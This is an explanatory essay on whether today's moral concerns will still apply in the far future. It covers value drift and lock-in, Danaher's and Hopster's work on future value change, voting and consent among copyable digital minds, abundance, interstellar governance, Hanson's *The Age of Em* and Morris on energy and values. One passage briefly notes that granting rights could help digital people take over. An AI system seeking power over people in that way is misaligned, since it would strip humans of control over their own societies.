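# Will today's moral concerns still apply in the far future?

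## What the claim says

Ethicists and people who study the long-term future ask whether today's moral concerns will still apply centuries, millennia or longer from now, when technology, institutions and even the kinds of beings that exist could have changed beyond recognition. Some writers infer from such change that present morality is little guide to what will matter then. Others reply that only today's disputes will pass, while the values underlying them will last, or that people can make those values last. The answer matters most to longtermists, who hold that effects on the long-term future are a key moral priority, or the main one. They have to choose now what to work on for people they cannot consult.

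Attempts to forecast values go back at least to the 1960s. Rescher (1967), in *Value-Considerations in Public Policy Issues of the Year 2000*, tried to identify the probable and possible changes in values that policymakers in 2000 would have to carry out. Two years later he and Kurt Baier edited *Values and the Future*, a book on technology and American values. According to a review in *Reason*, it included forecasts of how a wide range of inventions would affect those values up to the year 2000.

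The present dispute took shape in 2013 as a disagreement about where altruistic effort does the most good. In February, Christiano (2013) wrote in *Why might the future be good?* that he expected altruistic values to gain influence over time, and so worried more about disruptions than about what people value. In April, Tomasik (2013) argued nearly the opposite in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, partly because values seemed to him easier to change than the odds of human extinction. In June, in *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) called the hope of changing long-term social values "far-fetched" and added that success would not be particularly desirable.

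Moral advocacy, also called values spreading, is the attempt to change what people value, here in order to affect the far future. Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* describes the hope as a lasting influence on our society or its successor. It is unclear how much of that influence would last. Suppose a campaign persuades one more person in a hundred to care about animals, and a tenth of that change survives into the far future. Then the share of people who care is higher by one in a thousand, for as long as the effect holds. The surviving fraction is the pass-through, and nobody has measured it over such long periods.

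### Three separate claims

A campaign might ask supermarkets to stop selling eggs from caged hens. Whether hens may be kept in cages is a public issue, meaning a question that people dispute at a given time, as Americans once disputed the prohibition of alcohol. Most supporters of the campaign presumably also believe that animal suffering counts. That belief expresses a fundamental value, something they care about for its own sake and which explains their positions on many issues, from fur to slaughterhouses. Calling a value fundamental does not imply that it will last. Supporters may also want clearer labels on egg boxes, but only because labels help hens. Labels have instrumental value for them, so they would drop the demand if something else helped hens more.

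The campaign concerns hens and eggs, which may not exist in a future where most minds are digital. A digital mind runs on a computer, whether someone copied it from a human brain or built it another way. The circumstances of such a future differ from ours, where "circumstances" means the technology, economy, institutions and kinds of beings among which people apply their values.

Someone who says that today's morality will be irrelevant to the far future could mean that its circumstances will differ greatly from ours, that its inhabitants will hold very different values, or that present concerns are a poor guide to what anyone should do now for its sake. None of these claims implies the next, though people often combine them into a single argument as if each did.

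A change in circumstances need not change fundamental values. The inhabitants of the digital world might believe that suffering counts in any mind, whatever the mind runs on. They would have no opinion about cages, but they might argue over whether the owner of a computer may run a mind that is in pain. A visitor from our time would find every public issue new but would recognize the fundamental value. The philosopher John Danaher allows for this case in *Axiological Futurism*, where he observes that people may stay committed to the same abstract value while they develop new concrete conceptions of it. People still value justice, for example, and progressive taxation is a recent idea of what justice requires. To get from new circumstances to new fundamental values, one has to add that circumstances shape what people care about for its own sake as well as how they apply it. This causal thesis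 may be true, but predictions about technology do not establish it.

Values can also change without a change in circumstances. Danaher lists argument, personal example and fear among the things that have led people to adopt a new morality, and any of these can work without a change in technology. He also complains that writers on the future often make the opposite error. They expect enormous technological change but assume, without saying so, that people will still judge the results by roughly today's values.

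Even if future values differ from ours, it also doesn't follow that our present concerns are a poor guide to action. If the inhabitants of the digital world cared nothing for suffering and ran minds in pain because doing so took fewer resources, a supporter of the egg campaign who learned this would have no reason to give up her concern. She might well conclude that she should do something about that suffering now. Danaher argues more generally that a person convinced that current morality is correct should still care how it might change, if only to protect against the change. Her concern would be a poor guide if the pass-through were close to zero, so that nothing she did could affect which values prevail, or if the good of future people consisted only in getting what they themselves value. Both are serious positions, but neither follows from the claim that values will differ.

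Present concerns can also be a poor guide to the far future when values do not change. If everyone in the digital world still cares about suffering but there are no hens, then a campaigner who chose to work on cage sizes to influence the far future chose badly, unless the campaign also strengthened concern for suffering. The strength of the claim therefore depends largely on whether "present concerns" means specific issues like cage sizes or the values behind them. Cage sizes are easier to dismiss than suffering, and an argument that succeeds for cages does not automatically apply to suffering.

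### The parts of a value system

"Values will differ greatly" is still vague, because a set of values has parts that can change separately. In a 2021 paper, Danaher proposes a systematic study of how values could change, which he calls axiological futurism (an axiology is a theory of what is good and bad). He divides an axiology into four parts. The first is a list of goods and bads. The second is the moral circle, the set of beings who can be benefited or harmed in a way that counts morally. The third is a ranking of these goods and beings, which also separates goods that are valuable in themselves from those that are valuable only for what they bring. The fourth is the attitude people should take toward what is valuable, such as producing as much of it as possible or protecting what exists.

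In the egg campaign, the bad is suffering and the moral circle includes hens. The ranking puts a hen's relief above a small saving on a box of eggs, though probably below a child's life. Supporters who agree on everything else may differ in attitude. One wants as little suffering in the world as possible, while another wants never to take part in cruelty. Today both boycott the same eggs. In a world of digital minds, the first would focus on wherever suffering was greatest, while the second might be satisfied once no mind suffered because of her.

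Danaher then gives three ways an axiology can change. The moral circle can expand or contract, people can add to or remove from the list of goods and bads, or they can rank goods or subjects differently. He interprets the end of slavery and women gaining the vote as either an expansion of the circle or a move toward equal rank within it, and the rise of fascism and nationalism as either a contraction of the circle or a demotion of some subjects within it. As religion lost influence in industrial societies, many people removed premarital sex from the list of bads.

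There are four parts here but only three kinds of change, with a change of attitude missing. Danaher suspects that the attitude may belong to the theory of right action, which he sets aside because he thinks people need to know what is good, and who can be harmed, before they can work out what to do. For example, someone who denies that hens can be harmed sees no moral question about cages, or at most an indirect one. He concedes that philosophers in the Kantian tradition reverse this order. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, restores the fourth kind when he restates the scheme, and allows that people's preferred pattern for distributing goods may also shift, for example from the greatest total to enough for each. That seems right, since two societies could agree on what is good and for whom and still turn out very different.

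How much change counts as "great" also depends on how specifically one describes the values. In Hopster's account, privacy went from a physical notion to an informational one. The general concern for privacy lasted, but concern about who may enter one's house gave way to concern about who may read one's data. Anyone who claims that human values have or have not persisted should say how specifically they are describing those values. A description as abstract as "people want good things for those who matter" will always be true, but it is too general to help a campaigner.

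These are changes in content. Several processes could bring them about, and they give very different grounds for worry or comfort:

- Value drift is change in the values of a person, a society or a line of successors that nobody chose and that need not be an improvement. Christiano gives the case of a charitable foundation that can grow only by hiring. Each new employee brings some values from outside, and over time the foundation's values slide back toward those of the people available for hire.
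- Selection makes some values more common because their holders multiply, expand or win conflicts. It can happen without anyone changing their mind.
- Lock-in is a state in which a set of values or institutions is very unlikely to change again for an extremely long time.
- Convergence on reflection is agreement that people with different starting values would reach if they were better informed and thought for longer.

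A society might reach the same values by any of these routes. If the inhabitants of the digital world disregard suffering because they thought it through, a person alive today might wonder whether she is wrong to care about it, but she has no such reason to doubt herself if they disregard it only because minds that did so took over more computers.

That contrast depends on a distinction Danaher insists on, between predicting how values will change and judging how they should. The word "apply" in the original question blurs the two, because a concern can stop applying when nobody holds it any more, or when the thing it was about no longer exists or the concern turns out to have been a mistake. Danaher points out that even a believer in timeless moral truths can try to predict how values will change, since people's awareness of those truths has plainly varied.

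People who confuse the two may conclude that a practice is wrong because later generations will condemn it. Danaher notes that American judges have reached some constitutional decisions partly because they wanted to be on the "right side of history". The inference works only if values improve with time. People do tend to look back on expansions of the moral circle as progress, but Danaher sees no guarantee that the trend will continue, and some philosophers deny that including artificial beings would be progress. A reader of Buhler's *Predicting what future people value*, a short introduction to Danaher's subject, assumed that the purpose of the work was to learn from wiser successors. Buhler answered that the evolution of values is not directed toward wisdom, and that one might study where values are heading in order to change their course.

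### Can anyone study future values?

Buhler describes the view that research on future values wastes time and money. He thinks this view is tempting but badly informed. It holds that our descendants are unlikely to have values that are both very different from ours and predictable. If their values resemble ours, there is little to find out, and if they are very different, nobody can predict them.

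Buhler argues against both halves. He rejects the idea that values will stay much as they are, because they have changed throughout history and no one has given a reason to think the changes will stop with the present generation. He suspects an "end of history illusion", the tendency to admit how much one has changed in the past while expecting to change little in the future. But he allows that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities across most kinds of task) might arrive within years or decades and suddenly lock values in, and he considers this the most credible way for the future to keep values like ours.

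Buhler disputes the idea that very different values are unpredictable, saying that researchers have already made significant progress. When a reader asked what progress he meant, he cited work by the economist Robin Hanson (1998) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) on how competition, for instance in a race to settle space, might weed out compassion. He granted that these were important considerations rather than successful predictions.

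This is a large concession, because explaining how compassion could lose out gives a reason to take the possibility seriously but doesn't show how likely it is. Later in the same discussion, Buhler addressed whether evolution might favour people who want to abolish suffering by genetic means, a project of the philosopher David Pearce. He thought this could happen only in worlds so unlike ours that the opposite might happen too, and where anyone's opinion about which was more likely would be "worth nothing". He added that he had become more sympathetic to some version of the position he had criticised. His case against stable values is the stronger half of his reply, and it makes the other half more pressing, because somebody must then try to foresee how values will change.

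Danaher's anatomy supplies a better answer to the dilemma than the one he gives. The dilemma assumes that a value system as a whole is either like ours or unknowable. But someone might have decent grounds for expecting the moral circle to include some digital minds, and none for guessing how their interests will rank against those of humans. Knowledge can also be conditional (if minds become easy to copy, disputes about copying will follow), or it can rule out some possibilities. A planner can use all of this partial knowledge without forecasting the whole value system.

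Danaher responds by setting a more modest aim than prediction. He accepts Karl Popper's objections to prediction in social science, which are that history happens only once and that people react to predictions about themselves. He therefore thinks researchers should map the range of value systems that societies might come to hold, and the routes between them, much as a planner draws up scenarios. Part of this work is conceptual. For example, philosophers distinguish equality of opportunity from equality of outcome, and a society may score high or low on each, which gives four combinations to consider. The rest is causal, and Danaher draws on history, comparisons between cultures and psychological experiments for evidence of what moves a society from one value system to another. He wants groups from several disciplines to do the work together, because a single author tends to follow one favourite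 technology to one favourite conclusion.

A deeper objection is that people cannot think their way out of their own morality. Psychologists and philosophers have described "imaginative resistance", the trouble readers have with a story that requires them to endorse a moral attitude contrary to their own. Danaher replies that historians and anthropologists often describe alien moralities without adopting them, just as a historian of science can explain what it was like to believe in phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning released. He thinks the resistance makes it harder to judge future values than to describe them. This is plausible, since it is easier to describe a society that feels no pity than to see what could be said in its favor.

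Still, a map without probabilities is of limited use to someone deciding where to put effort, and Danaher's own example shows how hard it is to extend such a map far into the future. He sketches a triangle of societies that give priority to individual, collective or artificial intelligence, each with matching values. The sketch covers the coming decades and keeps humans as the primary moral subjects, a choice he defends as more feasible in the short to medium term. That assumption would be one of the first to fail in a future where most minds are digital.

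Danaher admits that the space of possible value systems is vast and includes absurd ones, such as one whose only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. He proposes using existing moral theory to narrow it, since that theory already suggests the kinds of goods a system could include: pleasure, knowledge, friendship, beauty, health and so on. Hopster objects that past moral change has not stayed within any such list. Sustainability became a widely endorsed value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and it does not seem to reduce to the items Danaher names. Chastity, meanwhile, lost much of its moral weight in the West from the 1960s, and birth outside marriage, a grave moral matter in England until the early twentieth century, is now hardly a moral issue there. Hopster may be treating the list as more rigid than Danaher intended, since it ends in "and so on".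 But the objection still applies to any attempt to infer the limits of future morality from present-day philosophy.

Hopster considers only realistic possibilities. A future state of affairs is realistic if our background knowledge doesn't exclude it and something positively supports it, such as a well-understood mechanism that could bring it about or a past precedent. The knee-scratching world meets the first condition but not the second. A digital world whose rulers give no weight to the suffering of most minds has more support, because societies have often denied full moral standing to most of the beings in their power.

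When the purpose is to guide decisions, Hopster would further narrow the range of futures to consider, using an approach borrowed from climate policy. He recalls that in 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rated an overturning of the Gulf Stream this century as highly unlikely. He thinks it was probably still a realistic possibility, and that planners should consider it because the harm would be so great. He likewise advises people to ask first which changes in values would do the most damage, then check whether those changes are realistic, rather than try to rank every possible future by likelihood. This suits his main audience, engineers who want their designs to survive a shift in values. It works less well for choices about the far future, because many disasters will pass so lenient a test and people will still need some idea of their relative likelihood to choose among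 them.

The test also becomes harder to apply further into the future. Hopster suggests identifying the main challenges that societies will face over the next few decades and asking what moral response each is likely to provoke. There are many precedents for predictions on that timescale. But no society of digital minds has ever existed, and precedents from human history apply only to the extent that such minds would live under similar pressures. A claim about their values therefore has to rest mostly on a mechanism and an account of the conditions in which it would operate.

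## How far-future circumstances could differ from ours

Moral rules rely on unstated facts. "One person, one vote", for example, works only if a voter cannot become a hundred voters overnight. If such a fact stopped being true, people could still believe in the rule and follow it exactly, but it would no longer serve its purpose. Four changes could have this effect: minds that people can copy, minds that can edit their own desires, material abundance, and settlements too far apart to share a government. All four are speculative, but if people did settle other star systems, the speed of light would make communication delays unavoidable.

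### Copying and the vote

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that anyone with enough hardware could copy a digital mind as easily as people now copy software, and that each copy would be mentally mature from the start. A population of digital minds could grow as much within a fraction of one human lifetime as a human population does in centuries.

Suppose Ada is one of 100 voters with one vote each. She makes 99 copies of herself, and all of them register to vote. She and her copies now hold 100 of the 199 votes. The copies presumably agree with her about everything on the day she makes them, so her share of the vote has risen from 1 percent to just over 50 percent, and she can win any election.

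If people could quickly make copies of themselves who shared their opinions, one person could decide every election, even though everyone still had exactly one vote. Giving each person one vote has expressed political equality only because people multiply slowly and unpredictably. A couple with ten children also adds voters, but they have to wait about eighteen years and cannot count on the children's support.

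*Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked readers what should happen to democracy in a world where minds can be copied. One commenter thought that giving each instance a vote would severely restrict legal copying, and saw a large majority of copies without votes as one likely outcome. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) similarly write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change the voting rule or regulate the creation of minds.

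Someone who cares more about political equality than about the wording of the rule could have Ada and her copies share the single vote she had before. Shulman and Bostrom suggest this as one option. They defend it by asking what humans would accept for themselves, and they expect that if people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change so that nobody could win by paying for the most "voting-clones". Ada's group would then have one vote in 100, and she would gain no voting power by copying herself.

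Giving each of Ada's copies a hundredth of a vote works well at first, but less well as the copies diverge. Twenty years later, one is a nurse, another runs a business, and several have come to despise Ada's politics. Each lives under the same laws as the other 99 citizens but still has only a hundredth of a vote. Keeping the original voters equal now requires unequal votes for people who live in the same town. The town could give copies full votes once they had diverged enough, but the idea of political equality doesn't determine how much is enough. Any fixed threshold would also let Ada gain votes by making copies and having them become different over time in whatever way the law measures.

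Bostrom and Shulman propose that if two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, however they came into existence. This principle strengthens the copies' complaint. They add that equal status does not always require equal treatment, and that a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive for making them. That seems a reasonable way to deal with Ada, but it is harder to justify to a copy who had no part in the offence.

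Votes could also depend on mental speed. In *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting a society of brain emulations, or "ems", Hanson (2016) thinks one vote per em works badly. He considers speed-weighted voting feasible, though it would need intrusive monitoring. He also estimates that running an em costs roughly in proportion to its speed. So if Ada divided her existing hardware among 100 slow copies, their votes would add up to one, but if she bought enough hardware to run them all at full speed, she would have 100 votes again. The scheme stops people from multiplying their votes for free, but it lets them buy votes by buying hardware, which few believers in political equality would accept.

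The remaining option is to keep "one person, one vote" and limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. They think societies would soon require permits, or a bond from parents to cover each child's needs. They are probably right, but societies would then be keeping the voting rule only by limiting people's freedom to reproduce.

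All of this assumes that the copies are persons with a claim to vote. Philosophers usually ask whether an AI system is sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a system could be a person in politics without being sentient. They rely on John Rawls, for whom full membership of society requires the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They do not think that current systems have these capacities or that future ones will acquire them spontaneously, but engineers may soon be able to build them in.

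Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour accepting such systems as persons and rethinking what persons owe one another, rather than simply giving the systems human rights and duties. Artificial persons would differ from humans in what makes them the same person over time, what keeps them in existence and why they cooperate. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also note that people exercise Rawls's two capacities over a complete life, so an instance that runs for a few minutes might be sentient without clearly being a person. This would deal with copies that someone makes on the morning of an election and deletes that night, but not with Ada's copies, who intend to stay.

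Refusing the vote to every digital mind would avoid the counting problem but raise a different moral problem. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind like an ordinary adult's, who has no say in the laws she lives under and is not even allowed to express political views. The paper suggests that she may be wrongfully disenfranchised. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites existing law as a reason for caution about giving AIs the vote. Corporations cannot vote, and if they could, the people in charge of them would have several votes each.

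*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for giving digital people more modest rights, such as the rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans for harm. It also warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take over, by giving them more legitimate power. Nobody has tested these arguments on an actual case, because they concern beings that do not exist.

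Forecasts of public opinion are just as speculative. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey of 67 experts, about 50 of whom answered the relevant questions. The median forecasts were that ten years after the first digital mind is created, 60 percent of citizens would believe that digital minds exist, 50 percent would favour giving them basic protection from harm, and 30 percent would favour giving them further civil rights. The experts disagreed widely about whether the subject would become one of the five most contentious issues in American politics. The median probability was 37.5 percent, and the middle half of the answers spanned almost 59 percentage points.

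### Minds that can edit what they want

Much of present morality relies on asking people what they want. Suppose an employer offers a digital mind unpaid work for sixteen hours a day, and it refuses. The employer then edits the mind's desires so that it loves the work and asks again, and it agrees enthusiastically. Consent normally justifies an arrangement because the person's wishes exist independently of the offer and could have led her to refuse, but here the employer determined the answer by editing those wishes.

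Also requiring consent to the edit may not be enough, because a mind might agree under pressure from an employer or a political movement, and the edit might remove any wish to reverse it. Bostrom and Shulman worry about such self-protecting changes. One safeguard they suggest is saving earlier states of a mind, which could observe the effects of an edit and then approve or veto it.

Giving a person's earlier wishes priority over their later ones would protect someone whom a movement had pressured into fanatical loyalty. It would also let a young bigot prevent himself from becoming tolerant. People who value self-determination want each person's life to follow that person's own wishes, but they have no obvious way to choose when the earlier and later wishes conflict.

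A newly created mind cannot be asked beforehand what motives it wants. Parents can leave their child's genes alone, but programmers must give a mind some set of motives. Shulman and Bostrom think this makes it more reasonable for programmers to choose motives with good consequences, including support for the rights of existing humans. In their later list, they accept that designing motives is not wrong in general, but deny that consent alone reliably protects the resulting minds. An unusually compliant mind could copy itself until the copies formed an enormous exploited underclass, all of whom had agreed to the terms. Bostrom and Shulman also say that people should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created. This recommendation relies on a judgment about what is good for the mind rather than on its consent.

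That judgment is also difficult if a good life means getting what one wants. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a designer could make minds whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. Someone trying to satisfy as many preferences as possible might fill a warehouse with these minds and do nothing more for them, since their wish is already satisfied. Some philosophers would refuse to count such unreasonable preferences. But a designer could give the minds ordinary desires for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources. Anyone who finds this second warehouse disappointing has to explain what is missing from the minds' lives other than getting what they want.

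### When nobody needs anyone's effort

Most people think that people who can contribute should do so, and that hard work deserves a reward. Both ideas would lose their force if machines did every job better than people at almost no cost. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that rules of property would be useless if nature supplied everything in unlimited quantities. Rawls later counted moderate scarcity among the conditions under which questions of justice arise.

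Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what would be left for people to do in such a world. Losing paid work is the easier part, because people could turn to sport, study or raising children. But much of what people do in their free time also serves a purpose that technology might serve better. People exercise to stay healthy and study to learn things, so a pill for fitness and a device that installs knowledge would remove those reasons. A machine might even care for children better than their parents do. Industriousness, thrift and usefulness to others would be among the first values to lose their purpose.

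Bostrom thinks much of what people value would remain. Pleasure and the experience of beauty do not depend on anyone needing them. People could still do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. They could also keep traditions and personal ties that require them to act in person, since a machine cannot keep someone's promise to visit a friend.

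Whether this is enough depends on why achievement matters, which people have rarely had to settle. A surgeon who saves a life shows skill and meets a need. In a solved world she could still use her skill, perhaps by operating on simulated patients, but no one would need her to. Some people would say she had lost nothing important, while others would say she had lost the whole point of being a surgeon. Both groups could be applying the values they hold today.

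Abundance also depends on how many people share it, so it may end if digital minds copy themselves in large numbers. Suppose a tax pays for a basic income of 10 units a year for each of 100 people. If the population grows to 10,000 and the revenue stays the same, an equal share is 0.1 units, which might keep a digital mind running but would not feed a human. Dividing the money according to how much each recipient benefits would leave humans with even less. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. To avoid this, a society would have to favour humans over beings with equal status and greater need, or restrict how fast those beings reproduce.

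*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper conflates two cases: a single mind that gains more well-being from a resource than any human could, and digital minds that outweigh humans because there are so many of them. Anyone who counts people's needs equally is used to the idea that a thousand people can outweigh one, so the basic-income problem applies familiar principles to unfamiliar numbers. A single mind with a claim larger than humanity's, however, would be a much stranger challenge.

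Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. If total wealth becomes astronomically large, even that share could make humans very rich, and the digital minds would lose almost nothing. Shulman and Bostrom admit that the harder part is making the deal last once digital minds outnumber and outpace humans.

### Governments light-years apart

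A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the sun, and a reply takes just as long. If a settlement 50 light-years away sent its votes to a parliament on Earth, the settlers would learn the result a century after voting. They would have an equal say in the laws, but if they lived about as long as people do now, few of those who voted would live to learn which laws had passed.

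Fast minds would face the same problem over much shorter distances. Hanson expects a typical em (a brain emulation) to run at 1,000 times human speed, and he calculates that such ems must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. A signal takes at least 0.13 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth and return, which would feel like more than two minutes to them. A message to the nearest star and its reply would take over 8,000 years of their experience.

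People who think laws need the consent of those who live under them would probably let each settlement govern itself. That works until a settlement does something others cannot ignore. Bostrom and Shulman note that almost all future resources, even within the solar system, lie in outer space, so existing borders and property rights are not a stable framework. A society that reached those resources first could grow until the others were powerless against it.

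A settlement might also abuse minds within its own computers. Bostrom and Shulman believe that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can hold a mind, because someone could secretly create, imprison and mistreat minds there. If the settlement were 50 light-years away, news of the abuse would take 50 years to arrive, and help would take at least another 50 to get there. Respect for self-government is a poor reason not to intervene when the victims have no say in the government, but the victims may no longer exist by the time help arrives.

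One partial solution would adapt Bostrom and Shulman's idea of "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement. If every expedition carried identical copies, the settlements would share a constitution without sharing a government, though they would struggle to amend it together if it turned out to be bad.

### *The Age of Em*

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* is the most detailed forecast of a society of copied minds. Hanson assumes that engineers can scan a human brain and run a working model of it cheaply, then applies standard results from economics and other fields to work out what would follow. In his forecast, employers make many copies of the most productive people. Competition drives wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware, and the economy doubles every few weeks. Humans can no longer earn wages but collectively become very rich from what they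 own.

In Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, most ems (computer emulations of human brains) are temporary copies that finish a short task and then end. Hanson expects ems to regard such a copy as a part of themselves they will not remember, and not to see its end as death. The ordinary rule against killing offers little help in deciding whether deleting such a copy is murder, because people made that rule for a world where nobody who died left a near-identical self behind. Hanson also expects poor, hard-working ems to value order, religion and work more than people in rich countries do now, and to value leisure and variety less.

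The forecast assumes that emulation will arrive before other kinds of AI reach human level, and Hanson expected those to be less than halfway there by then. It also assumes that engineers can make only a limited set of tweaks to the emulated minds, and he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that he was describing a likely scenario, not advocating it, and that the book covers what happens if ems are the first cheap human-level AI.

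That condition now looks unlikely to hold. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that no method had yet recorded every spike of every neuron in a whole brain, in any organism. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified biology and far too little data to match any particular brain. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human brain emulation is a few decades away.

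*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that emulation probably won't come before artificial general intelligence. It notes that the most advanced whole-organism simulation, of a tiny worm, reproduces basic movement but cannot learn. The post draws heavily on the *State of Brain Emulation* report, so it is not independent evidence about the state of the science. But its comparison with progress in AI is hard to dismiss, since Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe language-model agents that already reason across many fields and carry out long tasks. If other AI comes first, copying and low wages could still be problems, but Hanson's predictions about marriage or religion among ems would have much less support because they depend on the workers having human minds.

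The economist Bryan Caplan questioned whether those predictions would hold even if emulation does come first. Writing on Econlib in 2016, he pointed out that Hanson often reasons from how people usually behave, but also says employers will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan expects them to choose humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint. Hanson partly agrees, since he also predicts workaholics, but the objection still weakens any inference from ordinary human nature to a population that employers selected for being unusual.

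The book also covers a short period. Hanson told the interviewer that the em era might last only a year or two, after which "something else may happen, I know not what". A typical em, running at 1,000 times human speed, would experience that as one or two thousand years, but in calendar time it is hardly the far future.

### Problems that may recur

Hanson's world is strange, but a historian would recognize much of it. Ems compete for status, favour their relatives, fall in love and sometimes go to war. This suggests that present values could still apply in far-future circumstances. Wherever many agents with different aims share limited resources, some will want what others have, some will be at others' mercy, and some will probably suffer. People would then still need values such as fairness, honesty and compassion, whatever the public issues were.

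Technology would not remove every kind of scarcity. Energy and matter are finite, and Shulman and Bostrom note that the pleasure of high status is inherently scarce because not everyone can outrank everyone else. Conflict might also become more frequent. If a society that had a major war every fifty years ran a thousand times faster, a human living alongside it would see one about every eighteen days. Shulman and Bostrom also think attackers would have more to gain. Massacring a human population destroys a country's production, but an attacker who replaced a country's digital minds could keep using the hardware.

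Digital minds would also depend on others more completely than most adults do, because whoever controls the hardware could pause, alter or delete them. Hanson expects most ems to fear that someone will steal a copy of them for torture or slavery, and such thefts to inspire moral outrage and charity. Bostrom and Shulman say that software piracy could amount to kidnapping. Although the crime would be new, people today would easily see why it was wrong.

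The reply is persuasive for societies like these, but "any society of agents" is too broad. Bostrom and Shulman describe groups of minds with identical goals, whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group without hesitation. Threatening to punish an individual would not deter them, and they might have few disputes with one another that call for fairness. Designers might also make minds that do not suffer. Scarcity, conflict, dependence and suffering are likely where minds are separate and vulnerable, as human minds are, but future agents might not have minds like that.

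A more basic objection is that our moral concepts may stop applying. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a LessWrong response to Bostrom and Shulman, calls parts of their list too conservative and too anthropomorphic. It argues that Bostrom and Shulman adapted the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that the Declaration's basic categories would not survive an intelligence explosion, a very rapid growth in AI abilities. This seems correct for rights that attach to countable individuals, as Ada's electorate shows, but less so for suffering, which can be bad even if nobody can say where one person ends and another begins.

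Anyone who wants to reduce suffering will sometimes need to know how much there is. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience. Someone who denied this would see no additional harm in running a mind in pain a second time. Concern for suffering does not by itself settle who is right.

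## How changed conditions have changed values

If circumstances shape what people care about, as well as how they apply it, history should contain cases in which new values followed a new technology or economy. Hopster's example of chastity may be one. While contraception was unreliable, sex before marriage could leave a woman with a child and no husband, and her parents might have to support her and the child. So parents had a strong reason to teach their daughters to wait, and churches punished those who did not. Reliable contraception removed much of the danger. Some couples stopped waiting and came to no harm, so parents and churches had less reason to enforce the rule and gradually enforced it less. Children then grew up among adults who had ignored the rule, and many never learned to feel that breaking it was wrong.

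Values change mainly in the last of these steps. The first couples to break the rule may still have believed in it and felt guilty, while their grandchildren saw nothing to feel guilty about. How deep the change went depends on why parents cared about chastity. If they cared only because they wanted their daughters to be safe, the rule had instrumental value, and the fundamental value they placed on their daughters' safety survived. If they had come to value chastity for its own sake, contraception helped to end a fundamental value within a few generations. Historians can usually find out what people did, and sometimes how they answered surveys, but neither shows clearly which kind of value changed.

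### Energy and hierarchy

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the archaeologist and historian Ian Morris argues that over the last twenty thousand years, each way of getting energy has allowed only certain kinds of society to succeed, and each kind of society has rewarded people for holding particular values.

Foragers lived in small, mobile bands with little to store or inherit, so nobody could easily make others obey. According to the Commonwealth Club's summary of a 2015 talk by Morris, people in such bands did better if they valued equality but were ready to settle problems violently. Farming fed far more people but depended on heavy labour and on land and stores that someone could own and tax. Most farmers came to accept the rule of lords over peasants and of husbands over wives. Economies that burned fossil fuels did best with educated workers who could change jobs and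 buy factory goods, and people in them came to favour democracy and gender equality.

Morris compares estimates of how much energy people captured with what archaeologists, anthropologists and historians know about their attitudes. By his estimates, foragers captured roughly 5,000 to 10,000 kilocalories per person per day, counting fuel as well as food. Farmers rarely captured more than 30,000, and Americans today use about 230,000. Morris also recalls meeting a farmer on his first dig in Greece, in 1982, who was riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him with a heavy sack. When asked, the farmer said she wasn't riding because she didn't have a donkey.

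The broad pattern Morris describes is probably real, since kings and lords were common among farmers and rare among foragers. Its cause is harder to establish. Industry spread around the world largely from Britain, often together with British or American power and ideas, so the move from farming to fossil fuels is close to a single case. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also ran on coal and oil, but they were less open societies. Morris can answer that both lost to more open rivals, but then his explanation depends on competition between societies as well as on energy's effects on the people in them.

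Morris printed replies from four commentators. Richard Seaford, a classicist, thought Morris was projecting modern capitalism's faith in competition and efficiency onto the past. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, doubted that such broad measurements could capture what life was like in a particular society. The novelist Margaret Atwood asked what people would value if civilisation collapsed. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values people hold from those they ought to hold. She argued that people cannot see their own values merely as adaptations to an energy source, because to value equality is to think that it really matters. Even if the Greek farmer accepted Morris's explanation of his values, he would still have to decide whether it was right for his wife to carry the sack.

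Morris expects the next energy revolution to make today's most cherished values no longer useful. If he is right, values will probably differ greatly in the far future, though that alone would not make today's values mistaken.

### The plough

Morris has only three kinds of society to compare. A narrower theory about farming allows a better test, because ethnographers have recorded how hundreds of societies farmed.

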